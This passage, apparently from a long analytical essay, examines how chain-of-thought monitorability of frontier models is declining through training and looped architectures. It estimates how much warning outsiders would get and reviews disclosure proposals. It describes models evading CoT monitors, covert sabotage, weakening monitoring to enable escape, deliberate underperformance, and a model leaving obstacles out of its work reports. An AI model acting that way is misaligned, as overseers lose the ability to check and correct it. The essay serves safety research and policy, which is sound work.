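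Both findings could be right if they describe different kinds of training. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reinforce instructions about how to reason, so a model may gradually stop following them over thousands of maths problems. Training on long tasks for users, with rules to follow throughout, could have the opposite effect. The amount of model-written text may also have changed between the two studies. These explanations are not established, but they suggest that control depends on choices a company could reverse. OpenAI says it is trying to understand the increase in control so that it can undo it in future training runs.

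Developers can also grade the chain of thought by mistake, when a grader that should see only the answer sees the reasoning too. OpenAI has disclosed such accidents in earlier models and says it found no harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that OpenAI's evidence can't rule out harm. OpenAI reported that the faulty grader was involved in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood imagines a model that mentions bad aims in one attempt in a thousand and learns from this grader to stop mentioning them. Its reasoning would otherwise stay the same, so its monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

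Training can change monitorability without a change in architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes extra training that restored monitorability in models that had lost it. The same training also improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks for models that had not been degraded. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A method like this might repair much of Astra's decline if the decline came mainly from control. If it came mainly from silent ability, the method could encourage the model to write more, but the model still wouldn't need the writing to reach its answers.

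### What the two measures miss

More control over the chain of thought doesn't always mean lower monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more of this control were no better at getting past monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) offers a reason, based on a comparison of twelve models. Models that were better at following instructions to add content to the chain of thought, or to change its style, were mostly easier to monitor, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also explains itself well. Only the ability to leave something out was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. A single score combines these abilities, so the rise from 16.1% to 60.9% could be more or less worrying depending on which kinds of instruction Astra learned to follow.

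The no-CoT measure has the opposite weakness, because a chain of thought can mislead even when the model needs it to solve the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four open models on difficult medical cases that the models could not diagnose without written reasoning. Changing the patient's sex strongly affected the diagnoses, but the models almost never cited the patient's sex as a reason. Such a bias requires no planning and could act within a single forward pass, while the written steps deal with the rest of the case.

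Astra's results suggest that neither measure captures everything. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds that the decline came mostly from tests of destructive actions, covert sabotage and health questions, where a model might have reasons not to write down its thinking. If the only cause were Astra's ability to solve tasks without writing out its reasoning, monitorability should have fallen wherever tasks had become easy enough to do that way, whether or not the reasoning was sensitive. The commentary accepts that this second pattern is present too. The finding about sensitive tests comes from reading a chart after the fact, and it could also mean that a more capable model is better at judging which thoughts would look bad.

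### GPT-6.2 and Claude

Monitorability declined further in OpenAI's next release. According to the system card, quoted in Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Its results on most alignment evaluations were similar to its predecessor's, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Monitors that could see both its reasoning and its actions still caught particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Perplexity fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the pretraining explanation predicts a further decline in monitorability, but the same decline would be expected from a design with more loops.

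According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Claude models used to have far more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models, but Astra has now caught up. The commentary suggests that Anthropic may have caused Claude's greater control by accidentally training on the chain of thought. Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos class, usually have more control than the smaller Opus class, which fits the finding from March that control grows with size. But newer models do not always have more control. With the standard prompt, Claude Mythos Preview had more than the later Mythos 5.1.

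## How much warning each path would give

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the public learned how far the model's monitorability had fallen. Learning this sooner would have given more warning, which is the time between a visible sign that silent reasoning is growing and the point at which a model can do enough of it for a harmful plan. Both points are hard to date, because nobody has established how much silent reasoning such a plan takes, and a sign that is obvious to a company's engineers may stay hidden from everyone else.

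### How much silent reasoning is dangerous

Ward and colleagues, whose study produced the trend in no-CoT time horizons, think a three-minute horizon may be enough for a single decision but probably not for a long scheme. They expect a 25-minute horizon to allow much more. After the Hugging Face incident, Arike, who worked on the same study, lowered the estimate of how much no-CoT reasoning would be dangerous. Arike argued in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that a model might only need to weaken the monitoring at one point, rather than plan a whole escape without CoT. If so, the dangerous amount is closer to what one hard decision requires than to what a long scheme does.

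A rough estimate by Joey Yudelson, which Arike cites, points the other way. Yudelson estimates that on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitor. In Ward and colleagues' experiments on open models, each 1.3-fold increase in layers went with a doubling of the horizon, so six to eight times the layers would correspond to seven or eight doublings. The horizon would therefore grow more than a hundredfold while success at hidden sabotage only doubled. That is reassuring if the success rate starts at 2%, but much less so if it starts at 40%, because one doubling would take it to 80%.

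The answer also depends on how reliably each silent step has to work. Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about a minute at 80%. A scheme with five silent steps would succeed about 3% of the time if each step worked half the time, and about a third of the time if each worked 80% of the time. Low reliability is an obstacle for a single agent that has to avoid being caught. It protects less against a model running as thousands of copies, because silent reasoning that produces nothing useful also leaves nothing for a monitor to read.

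Minutes are a crude measure, and Redwood Research proposes stress tests that would look for the threshold more directly. Testers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completed the side task undetected by a monitor reading its chain of thought. They would start with a simple request, then improve the prompt, then train the model to do it, partly in case it was deliberately underperforming. Redwood also suggests studying misbehaviour in real use to find the largest steps of reasoning that the model didn't write down. If those steps got larger with each release, people would have a warning based on the behaviour they fear rather than on arithmetic puzzles.

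### The gradual case

Since nobody has agreed on a threshold, one hour will serve as an example. The calculation that follows is simple arithmetic on Ward and colleagues' trend, not a forecast that they or anyone else has published:

warning = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. An hour is 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings. At the central rate of 373 days per doubling, that would take 4.4 years, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 8.2 years.

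| Threshold | Doublings from 3 minutes | Doubling every 167 days | Doubling every 373 days | Doubling every 691 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 25 minutes | 3.1 | 1.4 years | 3.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 hour | 4.3 | 2.0 years | 4.4 years | 8.2 years |
| 8 hours | 7.3 | 3.3 years | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

Doubling the threshold adds only one doubling time to the warning. If one person puts the danger at 25 minutes and another puts it at an hour, their estimates of the warning differ by about 15 months at the central rate, which is less than the difference made by uncertainty about the rate itself.

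The starting point is just as uncertain, since Ward and colleagues' interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. If the true value was 50 seconds, reaching an hour would take 6.3 years at the central growth rate. If it was 62 minutes, GPT-5.5 had already passed an hour.

Astra's jump has since removed much of the warning time. From a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, reaching an hour would take 0.6 to 2.0 doublings. At the central rate, models would get there between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. This assumes that the old trend resumes from Astra's higher level, which one model can't establish. The next few releases might add little if the jump came from a one-off change. But if it came from loops and OpenAI adds more of them, the horizon would grow faster than the old trend.

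Even so, gradual growth gives people several chances to notice it. Tests every six months would yield eight or nine readings over 4.4 years, with the horizon rising about 40% between readings. At the fast end, there would be only about four readings, with the horizon slightly more than doubling between them. The trend would still be visible, but there would be little time to agree on a response.

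### The abrupt case

The same ratio from open models gives a rough estimate of how much a sudden change in depth could matter. If every 1.3-fold increase in layers doubles the horizon, then doubling the depth would produce ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6, doublings of the horizon. That would lengthen it about sixfold, from 3 minutes to 19. At 373 days per doubling, a single release would cover 2.7 years of the trend. Tripling the depth would lengthen the horizon to nearly an hour. The day before such a release, the trend in past models could still put a one-hour horizon more than four years away, when almost no time was left.

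These figures are an upper bound for looping, because loops help less than new layers. Arike expects loops to raise the horizon more slowly, and says the researchers aren't very confident in the 1.3 figure even for ordinary layers. If loops produced only half as many doublings, doubling the depth would still raise the horizon as much as 16 months of the trend.

The ratio is no use for designs such as Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer. A thousand latent steps would multiply the depth by 1,000, and the formula would give a horizon of nearly five centuries. A real model would run into other limits long before that, but nobody has measured where. We therefore can't use past horizons to predict how capable such a model would be, and any warning has to come from knowing that a company is building one.

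### Early notice for a few people, late notice for many

A sudden design change should be easier to foresee than gradual scaling, because anyone who knows the plan can calculate the NLS depth, the measure of computation between readable outputs, before training starts. A board or regulator could object while the model is still a proposal.

But only people told about the plan get this notice. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that a shift towards latent reasoning could proceed "with no external signal until monitoring failures occur". They expect the most immediate outside sign to be approved users losing access to a readable chain of thought. That would reveal a model like Coconut, which reasons in steps that produce no text, but not looped or full-bandwidth models, which still produce text. Davies and Bearman therefore also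 want qualified outsiders to see details of the architecture.

Without those details, outsiders have to guess a model's design from its behaviour. One reader of Arike's essay recalled speculation in April and May that Anthropic's Mythos was a looped model, with a jump on one test as a possible hint. The reader asked whether anyone had found more evidence or a plausible refutation. A jump in test scores can have many causes, so such guesses are rarely conclusive.

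Far more people can detect gradual drift than a sudden design change. Anyone who can prompt a model and switch off its written reasoning can run a no-CoT test within days of a release, at little cost. Outside researchers ran this test on Astra. Testers don't need leaked information, and a company can't easily hide the result, although it can delay outside testing by keeping the model for internal use.

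Gradual drift has no obvious stopping point. Suppose a company released a model with a horizon of 9 minutes and its next model reaches 12. The new model is better at everything customers pay for, and nothing special happens between 9 minutes and 12, so it is hard to argue that the first was acceptable and the second isn't. The same difficulty will arise at 16 minutes and again at 21. A design switch requires a decision that others can oppose, whereas with drift, companies would have to set a limit in advance and keep to it even when a good product exceeded it.

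### A loop count that can go up after release

A looped model's depth may change soon after a company reports it. A few hours after the first press report about Astra's design, Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Arike found this reassuring and guessed that Astra runs three or four loops. Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but replied that it was consistent with a model whose depth is adjustable and currently set low, and that OpenAI could easily increase it.

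Suppose a model with 100 layers repeats its middle 50. Each token goes through 150 layers with two loops and 350 with six. Going from two loops to six would make the model 2.3 times as deep without changing its parameters or its name. By the upper-bound ratio, that increase is equivalent to as much as 3.3 years of the trend, and the change might take an afternoon. Customers might notice that each token took longer, but slow responses have many other causes, and nobody outside the company would notice anything if it added loops only for its own research.

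Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether it could improve this model's performance by running it at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training; whether the model showed an above-trend jump in opaque reasoning; and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in a future training run. Astra's no-CoT results have since shown fairly clearly that there was such a jump, though the test data may have been contaminated. The other two questions remain open.

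The experiments on Huginn and Ouro suggest that running more loops helps a model only if the developer trained it to use many. Whether the worry applies to Astra therefore depends on how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing how many loops Astra used in training and how its no-CoT scores change as it runs more loops. Arike lists a similar question, including at what point more loops stop helping, among those most worth answering.

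This affects what companies should report. Redwood Research expects the greatest depth in actual use to be the most important figure to track, and adds that the greatest depth a company could readily reach with good performance would also be informative. The second figure is better for early warning because the first could be out of date a week after it is published.

### Publishing depth

Redwood's September 2026 proposal is the most detailed plan for making a design switch visible. Companies would publish externally verified figures for the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. The definition includes internal prototypes because otherwise a company could spend a year building and using a model like Agent-3 in *AI 2027* without reporting anything.

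Redwood thinks outside evaluators could make these checks without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also report roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to designs that could allow more latent reasoning. A rise in either might be the earliest sign, since it would come before any large model with such a design existed.

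Redwood wants outside experts to review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and potentially also whenever a new method produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth. Without the second trigger, a company could switch designs just after one review and have half a year before the next.

Companies have reasons to resist disclosing this information. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to risk, but that sharing it carries a high risk of accidental leaks. A single depth figure would reveal much less than a full specification, but it would have to be more precise than Pachocki's. GPT-4's depth is secret, so outsiders can't convert a multiple of it into a number, and by the upper-bound calculation a factor of two leaves room for 2.7 years of progress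 in silent reasoning. Using an open model for the comparison, as Redwood suggests, would at least let outsiders do the conversion.

Published depth would do little to reveal drift, because a model can learn to do more with the depth it has.

### Publishing test results and perplexity

No-CoT tests fill that gap and also detect the effects of a design change, but they can only be run once a model has been trained. Redwood Research suggests a way to use them earlier in development. A company would estimate how much a new method raises silent ability and general ability, then compare those gains with the historical pattern. If silent ability rose far more than the pattern predicts, the method would deserve attention even if the model was still small.

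Davies and Bearman propose a wider set of five indicators: outside access to the chain of thought and architecture details, how legible the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how often a monitor misses harmful behaviour, and how much reading the chain of thought helps compared with watching actions alone. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fully reported the last indicator and only partly reported the other four. The companies' methods also differ, which makes their results hard to compare.

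Most of the five describe a finished model, so they would be better at recording a decline than predicting one. Voluntary reporting has still worked to some extent. Besides OpenAI's account of Astra, Anthropic has raised concerns about monitoring its Mythos models, and Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though its chain of thought remains legible and informative.

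Perplexity could give earlier notice of drift, because a company can measure it on the base model before reinforcement learning begins. Zvi's blog post *AI #196* reports that OpenAI called on other companies to publish their perplexity figures too, and proposed using perplexity to help set the pace of AI development. But OpenAI's own figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the general trend in silent reasoning kept rising, so relying on perplexity alone would have given false reassurance. Perplexity could also understate the effect of a design change, since small looped models reasoned better without writing than expected from their perplexity. It is most useful as a reason to run no-CoT tests early.

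### When a safety argument expires

In May 2026, four months before Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad warning about these trends by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The paper draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems, and concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that some losses could go unnoticed because companies don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

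One recommendation applies directly to scaling drift. Taylor and the other researchers want companies to state which properties a safety argument relies on and to forecast whether those properties will last, so that the argument doesn't "silently expire". One property they suggest tracking is what a model can do in a single forward pass.

For example, a company might argue that its models can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down, and that this will hold until the no-CoT horizon reaches 15 minutes. If the horizon is now 4 minutes, it would reach 15 in almost two years at the central doubling rate, but in only about ten and a half months at the fast one. A cautious company would review the argument well within ten months. These estimates would also stop applying as soon as the company changed its models' architecture. This example is invented, but OpenAI does call monitorability "a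 core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

How much warning is enough depends on what people can do with it. Taylor and colleagues recommend developing other forms of oversight as fallbacks. Companies are starting to use simple tools that read a model's internal states, but more ambitious ones are not ready for broad use in safety-critical work. If the ambitious tools need five more years, even the 4.4 years of warning in the central gradual case would be too short. Taylor's informal introduction to the study offers a more hopeful personal view, that people today can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things. But monitoring has to be running to catch them. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

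### Company commitments

A commitment can give warning if outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and a company can do that and still go ahead with a decision that reduces it. OpenAI's Astra model was a test of this kind of commitment. The company reported the fall in monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

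Stricter proposals followed. In October 2026, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published an open letter, quoted by Understanding AI, saying that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want to require developers to show that any departure from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. With this requirement, the warning would come before release, because the company would have to produce its evidence first. The requirement would work much better against a design switch than against gradual drift, because a rule couldn't easily define when a model that does more in each forward pass has departed from written reasoning.

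OpenAI has said it agrees with the letter that preserving monitorability takes an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, but it hasn't attached a number to that statement. A ceiling on depth or on the no-CoT horizon would let outsiders see a breach coming. A promise to value monitorability wouldn't, because it would be consistent with almost any test result.

### Press leaks and staff

The press report about Astra's design came out the week of the release, so it gave outsiders a few days' notice at most, but it led Pachocki to say something specific about depth within hours. Leaks can bring out facts that official documents omit, but nobody can count on them, and they depend on an employee or partner taking a risk.

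The formal channels also depend on staff, because Redwood's method of verifying depth relies on interviews and on employees willing to report false statements. OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers who wrote the open letter for a "significant breach of trust" and not for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes posts in which Korbak attributes the dismissal to months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and Balesni denies leaking intellectual property.

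Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell outsiders will probably say less, and a design switch is the change outsiders are most likely to miss without employees' help. Evaluators working inside a company would make outsiders less dependent on employees. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of this. How much warning the evaluators could give would depend on whether they see research prototypes or only models that are nearly ready for release.
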